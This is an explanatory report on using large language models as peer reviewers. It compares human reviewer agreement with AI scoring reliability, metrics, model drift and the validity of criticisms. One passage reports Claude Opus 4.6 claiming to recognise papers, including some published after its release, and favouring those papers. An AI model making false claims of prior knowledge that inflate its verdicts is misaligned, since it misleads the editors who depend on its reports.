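# AI reviewers alongside human reviewers in peer review: how reliable they are, how they disagree, and who makes the decision

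## How peer review reaches a decision, and how far human reviewers agree

In peer review, journals, conferences and research funders ask other researchers in the same field to judge work before publishing or funding it. Reviewers check the methods, look for errors and give an opinion on whether the work is new and important. Most do this unpaid and anonymously. In the second half of 2025, a major conference for the first time gave every paper in full review an extra report written by a large language model (LLM), an AI system that can read a manuscript and write about it.

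Peer review is under pressure from the growing number of papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to AAAI, one of the main conferences on artificial intelligence, rose from about 15,000 for 2025 to more than 30,000 for 2026. The organisers had to recruit over 28,000 people to handle them, nearly three times as many as the year before. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Journals have a related problem, because fewer of the people they invite agree to review. At five Elsevier journals, the share of review invitations accepted fell from 43.6% in 2010 to 30.9% in 2017, according to an earlier study cited in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues).

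### From submission to decision

A paper sent to the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 is a good example because the review procedure is public. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), who were in overall charge of reviewing that year as programme chairs, set out the dates and forms in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

Authors submitted anonymous papers by 28 May. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, recommended reviewers for each one. By 3 August, 99.7% of the papers had at least three reviews, and authors then had a week to respond. The reviewers and area chair discussed each paper, sometimes consulting the authors again. The area chair then recommended an outcome and wrote a meta-review explaining how the reviews, the authors' response and the discussion led to it. A senior area chair compared recommendations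 across several area chairs and considered borderline cases, and the programme chairs made the final decisions. Authors received the decisions on 28 September. The conference accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions (25.6%).

Four different things come out of this process, and it pays to keep them apart.

A criticism is one objection to one aspect of a paper, such as a missing comparison or a gap in a proof. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split the published reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into individual criticisms. The human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms each, and one had 72.

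A score is the number a reviewer gives a paper on the venue's scale. The NeurIPS scale ran from 1 ("Trivial or wrong") to 10 (the top 5% of accepted papers), and reviewers rated their confidence separately from 1 to 5.

A recommendation is a verdict passed to someone more senior in the review process. The NeurIPS area chair had to recommend either rejection or acceptance as a poster, spotlight or oral, and could note that the recommendation might move up or down.

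The binding outcome of peer review is the decision, which is not calculated from the reviewers' scores by a formula. At ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the main computational linguistics conferences, reviewers score papers from 1 to 5 in half points and an area chair writes the meta-review, but the conference's programme committee decides (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026, *Review Arcade*). At a journal, the handling editor does the area chair's work. An editor or chair can also reject a paper before full review, which is called desk rejection.

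Nearly all the evidence on consistency among human reviewers concerns scores and decisions. Two reviewers can give the same score for different reasons, so agreement on scores is weak evidence that they made the same criticisms.

### What counts as an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer is an LLM-based system that reads a manuscript and writes its own review. At AAAI-26, for example, a system produced one clearly labelled report for each of 22,977 papers, in addition to at least two human reviews per paper. The reports contained criticisms but no scores or recommendations, and they did not replace any human reviewers. Researchers who test AI reviewers, however, often ask them for scores.

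A person who uses a language model while reviewing produces an AI-assisted review. Under the more permissive of ICML 2026's two policies, reviewers could use a language model to understand the paper and polish their own text. They could not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, an outline of the review or the review itself, and they were responsible for every word they submitted.

Some reviewers submit AI-written reports as their own. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a commercial detector classed 15,899 of 75,800 reviews (21%) at ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, as fully AI-generated. Recent "human" scores therefore include some that a model chose, so they are not a purely human baseline.

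Two safeguards are common where AI systems influence decisions. Human ratification means that an AI system's recommendation takes effect only after an accountable person has examined and adopted it. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority or expertise, for example when reviewers disagree or someone raises an ethics concern.

### Reliability and validity

A review is reliable if another reviewer would say the same, and valid if its judgement is right. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, compare reliability to taking someone's temperature twice within moments. A thermometer is usable if its readings differ by 0.3 °C, but not if they differ by 3 °C. To extend the comparison, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is perfectly reliable but not valid.

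Committees can agree with each other and still make wrong decisions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the example of two committees that accept papers according to the length of the reference list. They would agree completely, but nobody would call their decisions correct. Cortes and Lawrence also argue that, since some decisions will be wrong, it may be better for the errors to vary, because a mistake that every reviewer shares excludes the same kind of paper every time. Hesselberg and colleagues likewise warn that very high agreement can be a sign that reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss.

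Reliability is much easier to measure than validity, because it requires only a second opinion on the same paper. Measuring validity requires a correct judgment of the paper's quality to compare with, and there is rarely one.

### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

The best evidence on how consistently committees accept or reject papers comes from two experiments at NeurIPS. In 2014 the programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, randomly selected about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and sent each to two separate committees. They divided the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees covered the same fields. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%). One committee accepted 44 papers, and the other rejected half of those.

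The 2021 chairs repeated the test on a larger scale. They made a second copy of 10% of the submissions, and each copy got its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair. None of these people knew that a copy existed. Authors learned of it just before the reviews came out and were instructed to answer the two sets independently. Among the 882 duplicated papers still under consideration at that point, the committees reached opposite decisions on 203, or 23.0%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Of the papers that one committee rejected, the other accepted 14.9%.

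If the two committees had each accepted papers by lottery at the actual average rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers, and each would have rejected about 77% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than they would have by chance.

The 23.0% also slightly understates disagreement, because the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and these count as agreements. Without them, the committees split on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%, which is very close to the 2014 rate. NeurIPS submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, so the results give no sign that growth had made decisions more arbitrary by 2021. They don't show whether the same is true of the much larger conferences of 2026.

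Much of the disagreement was over papers near the acceptance threshold. If a poster that "can be bumped down" counts as consistent with a rejection, and a rejection that "can be bumped up" as consistent with an ordinary poster, the 23.0% disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. The chairs later showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's file for the papers on which the committees had disagreed. Respondents called the paper borderline in 48% of answers, stood by the original verdict in 45%, and conceded that the other committee had been right in only 7%, but the answers covered fewer than half of these papers. In some cases one committee had found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. For 24 papers, the two committees disagreed even though each was unanimous.

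The committees agreed least on decisions that depend on individual judgment. One picked 29 papers for spotlights and orals and the other picked 25, with three in common. They flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethics review, again with three in common.

Both experiments have weaknesses. The 2014 sample contains few accepted papers, so Cortes and Lawrence's analysis puts the share that a second committee would accept again between 38% and a little over 60%. In 2021, some authors replied to reviewers only on the copy with the higher average score. This happened for 50 papers, but only two of them were accepted, so the effect on the headline figure is probably modest.

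### Why the score correlations differ so much

For scores, the usual measure is Pearson's correlation, *r*. It is 1 when two sets of scores plotted against each other lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

The published figures for agreement between human reviewers look contradictory. Baumann and colleagues report 0.180 across 112,180 pairs of ICLR 2026 reviews, and 0.137 in a sample of 60 papers. Hatzel and colleagues find 0.264 in a sample of submissions to ACL Rolling Review from 2024 and 2025. Cortes and Lawrence report 0.55 for NeurIPS 2014 after calibration, which corrects for reviewers who score consistently high or low. Hatzel and colleagues list 0.14 beside 0.55 and mention the calibration, and readers could take this to mean that calibration explains the gap.

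The ICLR and ACL figures compare one reviewer with another, while the NeurIPS figure compares the average scores of two committees. Averages vary less than individual scores.

The Spearman-Brown formula converts one into the other. Think of a score as made up of a part that all reviewers of the paper share and a part peculiar to the one reviewer. If the total variance is 1, the shared part is *r* and the peculiar part is 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* reviewers leaves the shared part alone and divides the peculiar part by *k*, so the reliability of the average is

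*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which simplifies to *k·r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*).

With *r* = 0.264 and three reviewers, the formula gives (3 × 0.264) / (1 + 2 × 0.264), or about 0.52. That is the correlation to expect between the average scores of two separate three-person committees, so ACL's 0.264 between individual reviewers and NeurIPS's 0.55 between committees describe roughly the same amount of agreement. Adding a fourth reviewer to each committee would raise the 0.52 to 0.59. The formula assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, and averaging does not remove a mistake they all make.

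The NeurIPS 2021 results support this reading. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 when the reviews first came out and at 0.586 at the end, close to the 2014 figure. Beygelzimer and colleagues do not mention calibrating the scores.

The calibration model splits each 2014 score into the quality of the paper (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general harshness or generosity (0.24), and that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper (1.27). Harshness is thus about 9% of the total variance, and removing it raises the correlation between two single reviewers only from 0.46 to 0.50.

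Cortes and Lawrence conclude from this that half of a calibrated score is subjective, and they treat the correlation of 0.55 between committees as confirmation. But their 0.50 applies to one reviewer. For the average of three reviewers, the same model predicts a correlation of about 0.75, well above the observed 0.55. One likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee influence one another in discussion, and this kind of model attributes the resulting agreement to the paper's quality. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse to 0.55 gives about 0.29 for a single reviewer, which would make about 70% of a score particular to the reviewer.

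ICLR's reliability is still lower. Its papers had 3.9 reviews on average, and even the average of four reviewers, each with a reliability of 0.18, has a reliability of only 0.47. This may be partly because the scores predate the authors' reply, and reviewers of the same paper tend to converge in discussion. The pool also seems to include model-written reviews, because its 112,180 pairs are about as many as all 75,800 reviews would yield.

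Correlation between reviewers also falls when the papers in a sample are of similar quality, because there are smaller differences for reviewers to agree on. In the ACL sample, it was 0.210 among accepted papers and 0.408 among rejected ones, though only 26 rejected papers had more than one review.

### Journals and grant panels

Reviewers agree little more at journals than at machine learning conferences, which are younger, more crowded and faster. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 journal manuscripts. The mean reliability of a single review was 0.34, or 0.23 under a method that gives large studies more weight. Smaller studies tended to report higher agreement, so the lower figure is safer. In studies that recorded categories such as accept or reject, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement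 beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), averaged 0.17.

The reliability of a single grant review looks similar across funders. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, having fixed their questions and methods beforehand. Reliability was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and 0.50 to 0.65 for an application's average score. For the average score to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good", the Norwegian Cancer Society would need eight reviewers per application and the Foundation Dam fourteen. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, found a single-review reliability of 0.26 in 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals in Austria.

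| Setting | Source | One review | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Baumann and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| ACL Rolling Review, 2024–25 | Hatzel and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| NeurIPS 2014 | Cortes and Lawrence | 0.29 (derived) | 0.55 (measured) |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Beygelzimer and colleagues | 0.31 (derived) | 0.58 (measured) |
| Journals, 48 studies | Bornmann and colleagues | 0.23 to 0.34 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
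| Norwegian funders | Hesselberg and colleagues | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.55 |
| Austrian Science Fund | Mutz and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.51 |

The values in the right-hand column are calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula, except where NeurIPS measured them. The NeurIPS rows assume three reviewers per committee. Some rows use plain correlations and others use measures that also fall when reviewers use different parts of the scale, so small differences between rows mean little.

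In the Norwegian data, stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so training or replacing the occasional harsh reviewer would change little. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, reviewers the funders had picked for their subject expertise disagreed more than panel members did, by about 15% of the average level of disagreement.

Some studies report much higher agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found it among the experts who rated a large set of European Union grant proposals, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. Such results call for caution, because reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high mark will score close together whether or not they can tell the proposals apart. Among the Norwegian funders, a typical score lay 0.54 points from the average for its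 application at the Foundation Dam and a full point away at the Kavli Trust. Yet single reviews were less reliable at Dam (0.18 against 0.26), because Dam's scores fell in a narrower range.

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* objects instead that Cohen's kappa is the wrong statistic and makes journals look worse than they are. Kappa can indeed be low when most verdicts fall into one category. With alternative statistics, reviewers at this German journal agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection. This is a reasonable objection to the kappa of 0.17, but it does not apply to the correlations.

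Agreement also depends on what reviewers are asked. *Structured peer review* describes a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals in which reviewers of 107 manuscripts answered a fixed list of questions. They agreed at least partly 72% of the time on the manuscript's flow and structure, but only 52% of the time on whether the statistics were appropriate and well reported.

### Whether the scores are right

There is less evidence on whether review scores reflect a paper's quality. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up its papers' citation counts. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly with citations, at 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers both reassure reviewers and attract readers.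 Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, score and citations correlated at 0.22.

Citations are a rough measure of quality, and accepted papers have similar scores, which weakens any correlation between scores and citations. Cortes and Lawrence interpret the results as a sign that reviewers are better at identifying weak papers than at ranking good ones. Grant review shows a similar pattern: in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable 81–82% of the time for poor applications and 33–35% for the best ones.

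Some of that gap arises because two reviewers will often agree on a "no" by chance when few applications succeed. Similarly, a lottery at NeurIPS 2021 would also have reversed far more acceptances than rejections. But reviewers do miss strong work. The most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of the papers it accepted.

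## Comparing an AI reviewer's scores with human scores and decisions

Human reviewers agree so little that their scores are a poor standard for judging an AI reviewer. An AI score that differs from a human score may be no worse than a second human's score. An AI score close to the human score may reflect good judgment of the paper, or only a safe guess near the average. Researchers usually report one of three measures, and each can make a poor reviewer look good.

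### What the usual measures hide

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the AI reviewer's score and the human score, which is often the mean of the scores from the paper's reviewers. If humans gave two papers 3 and 4, and the AI reviewer gave them 4 and 2, the error is (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5. An AI reviewer can get a low error by giving every paper the same middling score without reading any of them, because most human scores are near the middle.

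Correlation can be used to detect a system that gives every paper the same answer, but not one that scores every paper too high. A system that added three points to every human score would correlate perfectly with the human scores. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 score 60 ICLR 2026 papers. Its scores correlated at 0.26 with those of individual human reviewers, higher than the 0.137 between two humans in the same sample, but it gave an average of 7.3 out of 10 while the humans gave 4.3.

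An AI reviewer can agree with humans better than they agree with each other simply because its scores are less noisy. Suppose a single ICLR review has a reliability of 0.18, meaning that two human reviewers' scores correlate at 0.18. An AI reviewer that reproduced exactly the part of the score that reviewers share, with no noise of its own, would correlate at √0.18, or 0.42, with one reviewer and at about 0.68 with the average of four. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 with the mean human score for one of three models on 50 ICLR papers, and about zero for another. The 0.62 is impressive, but it should be compared with 0.68 rather than 0.18 because it is a correlation with an average.

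The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well scores predict acceptance. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC uses only the order of the scores, so a reviewer that would accept every paper can still have a high AUC. It also treats the committee's decisions as correct, although a second committee would have reversed many of them.

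### The ACL Rolling Review test

Hatzel and colleagues made the broadest comparison of models and prompts in 2026. They took 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, about a third of which had been rejected, and had six models review each one with five prompts. The prompts ranged from a simple request for a review to the venue's own guidelines combined with the persona of a strict senior reviewer. The four models with public weights reviewed everything three times, and the two GPT-5.4 models did so once. All six models read the submissions as text, with captions in place of the figures.

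For comparison, the researchers added a "reviewer" that always answers 2.5, the average human score rounded to the nearest half point.

| Model | Error, average of five prompts | Error, best prompt | "Best match" correlation, average of five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
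| Gemma-3-27B | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.10 | 1.21 | 0.18 |
| Always 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | none |

The constant answer had an error of 0.68, about as good as GPT-5.4 with its best prompt and better than every model's average over the prompts. The best prompt is the one with the highest correlation, so for some models its error is worse than their average over the prompts. The constant answer has an advantage because it uses the average score of this sample. But any venue knows roughly what scores its reviewers give, so a system that cannot beat the constant answer adds little as a predictor of scores.

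Results also differed between accepted and rejected papers. Every model's best prompt beat the constant prediction on accepted papers, where the constant's error was 0.75 points, but none did on rejected papers. Llama-3.3-70B's error on rejected papers was 1.61 points, compared with 0.53 for the constant. Hatzel and colleagues chose the best prompt separately for each group, which a venue could not do because it does not know in advance which papers it will reject.

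The reported error for human reviewers is 0.25, which would make them far more accurate than any model, but this figure looks too low. It seems to come from comparing each reviewer's score with an average that includes that same score, so a paper with a single review would have an error of zero. Rejected papers had about 1.1 reviews each, and the human error on them is an implausible 0.04.

The correlations have the opposite problem. Hatzel and colleagues compare each AI score with the closest human score, the "best match", and on that basis Qwen3.6-35B slightly exceeds the human correlation, 0.281 against 0.264. The human figure is an ordinary correlation between reviewers of the same paper, without selecting the closest score. In an extreme case, if every paper has one reviewer who gives 2 and one who gives 4, and the AI reviewer picks 2 or 4 at random, every AI score has an exact match.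 The best-match correlation is then 1, although the AI scores carry no information about the papers.

The two figures therefore cannot be compared fairly. Rejected papers allow a cleaner comparison because most have one review, which leaves no choice of which review to match. For these papers, the models' correlations, averaged over prompts, range from 0.04 to 0.19. The corresponding human correlation is 0.408, but it is based on 26 papers.

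### Changing the prompt, the run or the model

In the same test, GPT-5.4-mini's error on accepted papers was 0.58 with its best prompt and 0.88 on average. No prompt was best for all models, and no model had the same best prompt for accepted and rejected papers. Repeating a run with the same prompt changed a model's overall error by only about 0.02.

A venue can see a stable error rate in testing even though an individual paper's score depends on which run the venue used. At least one of three identical runs gave a different score in 40.5% of cases, and in 22.1% the scores differed by more than half a point. The rate ranged from 9% for Llama-3.3-70B under one prompt to 85% for Qwen3.6-35B under another.

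In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured how much each model's scores varied when it reviewed ten ICLR papers ten times. Scores typically deviated from a paper's average by about half a point on a ten-point scale for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Sonnet 4.6 was also less sensitive to prompts than the ACL models, as its average score rose only from 4.3 to 4.7 when the researchers removed instructions step by step.

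Replacing the model has a much larger effect. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) tested twenty models in November 2026 on ICLR 2027 submissions that were still under review. The review form runs from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and a 3 or 4 counts as favouring acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, favoured accepting 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers. Opus 5.5, released in September, favoured accepting 10% of the same papers under the same prompt. Gemini 3.8 Flash favoured accepting 68% of 60 papers, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen favoured 15%. In both comparisons, the first model also favoured every paper that the second one favoured.

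Prompting did not close the gap. When Guo told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that roughly the top 30% should get a 3 or 4, Opus 5.5 stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6 rose to 92%.

To find the source of the change, Guo removed every score and verdict from the reviews and had each version rate both its own criticisms and the other's. Averaged over the two versions as raters, the share of favourable ratings was lower for the newer version's criticisms than for the older version's, by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. The newer models therefore write reviews that read as more damning, and don't just grade the same objections more harshly.

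A rule that sends any paper the AI reviewer rates below 3 to a second area chair would have flagged 4 of 22 papers with Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 with Opus 5.5. If the provider updates the model from one year to the next, the same threshold can therefore flag a very different share of papers, even though nobody at the venue chose to change it.

The models agree more on how papers rank than on the ratings they give. Guo also asked each model for a paper's percentile among all submissions. The percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 correlated at 0.73 on 57 papers, although their shares of favourable ratings differed by 44 percentage points. If each version accepts its own top 30%, the two agree on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when they use their ratings.

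### Scores in a narrow band

Many AI reviewers use only a small part of the scoring scale. The clearest example is from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), which tested two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, on manuscripts in different quality groups. Human reviewers averaged 3.4 for clear rejections, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear accepts. Given only the text, the models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group.

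Stronger models do distinguish good papers from bad, but coarsely. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR 2026 submissions on similar topics: 100 orals (the papers the conference rated highest), 100 posters and 100 rejections. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave accepted papers a median score of 6 and rejected papers a median of 4, the same as human reviewers, while Gemini's medians were 8 and 6. The test statistics in the paper do not fit the stated group sizes, so the medians are safer evidence.

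Human ratings ranged from 0 to 10, but no model gave a 0 or a 10. The models also gave orals and posters the same median rating, while humans gave posters a median of 5.33 and orals 6.5. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored the orals significantly lower than humans did. Gemini scored them higher than humans did, but it also scored the other papers higher.

The chairs chose the orals after reading the human scores, so those scores were bound to separate orals from posters. Two NeurIPS committees that picked their best papers independently in 2021 had only three in common. A second committee would probably also fail to reproduce much of the first committee's choice of orals, so the same failure by an AI reviewer doesn't prove that it misses excellence that humans see.

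Newer models still score papers within a narrow range. In Guo's test of twenty models, 473 of 475 ratings were a 2 or a 3, compared with 60 of 72 in human reviews of the same papers. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each rated 23 of 24 papers a 2. The two models also gave a 1 or 2 in 34 of 40 reviews of papers that had won awards at major conferences.

Guo's percentiles contain some of the information missing from the ratings. On 40 ICLR 2026 papers with known outcomes, those two models' ratings had AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing, while their percentiles reached 0.66 and 0.72. The sample is small and deliberately includes very strong and very weak papers, which are easier to tell apart. Still, an editor who wants a number from an AI reviewer should ask it to rank papers, because its rating on the venue's own form may be almost uninformative.

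### How high agreement can go with weak prediction

Macharla Vasu and colleagues give the most favourable comparison with humans. In October 2026 they reported results for 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half accepted and half rejected, spread evenly over 21 research areas. For each paper they set one human reviewer's score aside and averaged the others. The AI and the set-aside human were each rated as 1 minus the distance between their score and that average, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was rated 0.882, above the human reviewers' 0.835, while GPT-5.5 (0.811) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.791) were below the humans.

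This design is fairer than the best match, because the human and the model are judged against the same target. Sonnet 4.6 predicted acceptance with an AUC of only 0.71. The researchers also turned its scores into probabilities of acceptance and calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected). Lower is better, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.215, modestly better than the 0.250 that comes from answering 50% every time.

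An invented example with six papers scored from 0 to 10 shows how both results can be true. The second column gives the average score from the other human reviewers. The next three columns give the scores from a human reviewer, an AI reviewer that stays near the middle, and a method that gives every paper the same score.

| Paper | Other reviewers' average | Human reviewer | AI reviewer | Always 5 | Decision |
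|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 | 5 | 5 | Accept |
| B | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 | Accept |
| C | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Accept |
| D | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | Reject |
| E | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | Reject |
| F | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Reject |
| **Alignment** | | **0.80** | **0.88** | **0.87** | |
| **AUC** | | **0.89** | **0.67** | **0.50** | |

The human reviewer is always two points away from the others, which gives an alignment of 1 − 0.2 = 0.80. The AI reviewer's average distance is 7/6, or 1.17 points, which gives 0.88. But the human mostly errs by scoring good papers too high and bad papers too low, and so puts accepted papers above rejected ones in eight of the nine possible pairs. The AI reviewer does so in the equivalent of six. The constant answer also aligns better than the human, although it gives every paper the same score.

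A similar effect probably explains part of Sonnet 4.6's result. Its average score on the 504 papers was 4.68, about midway between the median human scores for rejected papers and posters in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's sample. The AUC of 0.71 shows that its scores carry information about the papers, but its alignment of 0.882 doesn't show that it judges them better than a person would. That figure would be more informative beside the alignment obtained by giving all of those papers the same answer.

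Guo's comparison uses rank correlations, which give no credit for assigning every paper the same score. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated at 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, while a third human's rating correlated with that average at 0.23. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had similar leads over the human on 119 papers. The 95% intervals for all three leads just include zero, so the evidence is promising but not yet firm. The results are also consistent with the models doing better mainly because one human's rating is so noisy.

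### Predicting the real decisions

Baumann and colleagues compared how well human and AI scores predicted ICLR 2026 decisions. The AI reviews were those the detector had flagged among the reviews submitted to the conference. On the 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score had an AUC of 0.710.

Part of that gap comes from averaging. Only about a fifth of ICLR's reviews were AI-generated, so a typical paper in the sample had several human reviews and one AI review, and an average of several scores is less noisy than a single score. Baumann and colleagues repeated the test on the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind. The human AUC was 0.798 and the AI AUC was 0.751, so the gap shrank from 0.112 to 0.047, but the confidence intervals do not overlap.

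A more basic problem is that the area chairs had read all these scores before recommending a decision. The AUC therefore measures partly how good the scores were and partly how much weight the chairs gave them. If chairs discounted reviews that looked machine-written, human scores would predict decisions better even if both kinds of review were equally sound. The same problem affects the AUC of 0.884 for all reviews together. Any score that the chairs took into account would raise that figure, so it does not show that the AI reviews added something the humans had missed.

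Nor is it certain that a model chose the AI scores. A reviewer can generate the text and then pick the number.

Sonnet 4.6's AUC of 0.71 came from a single score that no chair saw, yet it equals the AUC for the AI reviews that chairs did see. The samples differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a good model's score has more predictive value than the comparison with human scores implies. A fair test, which none of these studies ran, would use the NeurIPS design of two committees for each paper and measure how well one committee's scores predict the other committee's decision. The human scores would then have no influence on the decision they were predicting, just like AI scores that chairs don't see.

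A further risk of testing on past decisions is that the model may already know them. When Guo gave Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 decided ICLR 2026 submissions, it claimed to recognise 28 and correctly named the first author in all 27 cases where it gave a name. Macharla Vasu and colleagues, like Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, guarded against this by choosing models whose training data ended before the decisions. Even that may not remove the problem. Opus 4.6, one of the models in the 300-paper comparison, claimed to recognise the paper in 11 of 39 reviews for Guo. It favoured accepting all 11, where about 5 would have been expected, although four had been rejected or withdrawn. It also claimed to recognise papers that appeared months after its release, so such a claim can accompany a higher score even when the model has no real memory of the paper.

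Guo fixed the analysis for up to 1,000 ICLR 2027 submissions and collected the AI scores ahead of the conference's decision announcement on 16 December 2026, so the AI could not have known the outcomes. This study should soon provide the cleanest evidence, though chairs will still have read the human scores used in the comparison.

### Consistent verdicts are not necessarily correct

Supporters of AI reviewers often say they are more consistent than committees. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models from 2024 and 2025: o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model compared papers two at a time, a chess-style rating system ranked the papers from the results, and the top 25% counted as accepted. Two runs of the same model, or two models from the same company, disagreed less often than the paired NeurIPS committees, which disagreed on about a quarter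 of papers.

The comparison favors the models because the second NeurIPS committee consisted of different people, whereas the second run of o1 used the same model. Comparing different models is closer to comparing two committees, and in that comparison the models' advantage became unreliable. Some pairs of models from different companies disagreed more often than a random baseline. Two random selections that each accept 25% of papers would disagree on 37.5% of them.

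A model can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) ran several models ten times on the same 100 items in each of two assessment tasks. Agreement between runs was high, with an average kappa of 0.885 in one task and 0.760 in the other. In the second task, Llama 3.3-70B with no worked examples in its prompt gave identical answers in all ten runs (a kappa of 1) but was right only 31% of the time.

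A majority vote over the ten runs beat a single run in only 14 of 64 combinations of model, prompt and task, and the average gain in accuracy was below 0.003. Repeating runs can reduce the run-to-run noise that Hatzel and colleagues found, but it does not correct errors the model makes every time.

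## Checking whether the criticisms are right and which errors are missed

Two reviewers can give a paper the same score when one has found a real flaw and the other has misread the methods section. To find out which criticisms are right, someone who knows the subject has to check each one against the paper. This takes hours per paper, so most researchers who compare AI and human reviews use a quicker judge, such as an editor, the paper's author or another AI model, and their results depend heavily on which judge they choose.

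### Scientists rate 2,960 criticisms

In a study that appeared in May 2026, Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, about half of them faculty members, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of the 82 *Nature*-family papers. The papers came from the physical, biological and health sciences, and each scientist rated criticisms of papers in a field they knew.

The human criticisms came from the journals' own first-round reviews. The AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which reviewed the preprint that the authors had posted before peer review. Each model could open the supplementary files and the authors' code, run commands and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so the models could not find the published paper or its reviews.

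The scientists made up to three judgments about each criticism. They first judged whether it was correct, meaning that the problem exists in the paper and the reviewer states it clearly. If it was correct, they judged whether it was significant, marginal (a typo, for example) or not worth raising. If it was at least marginal, they judged whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. A criticism passed all three tests only if it was correct, significant and well supported. After rating all of a paper's criticisms, the scientist named the paper's best and worst human reviewers.

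| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human on each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human on each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
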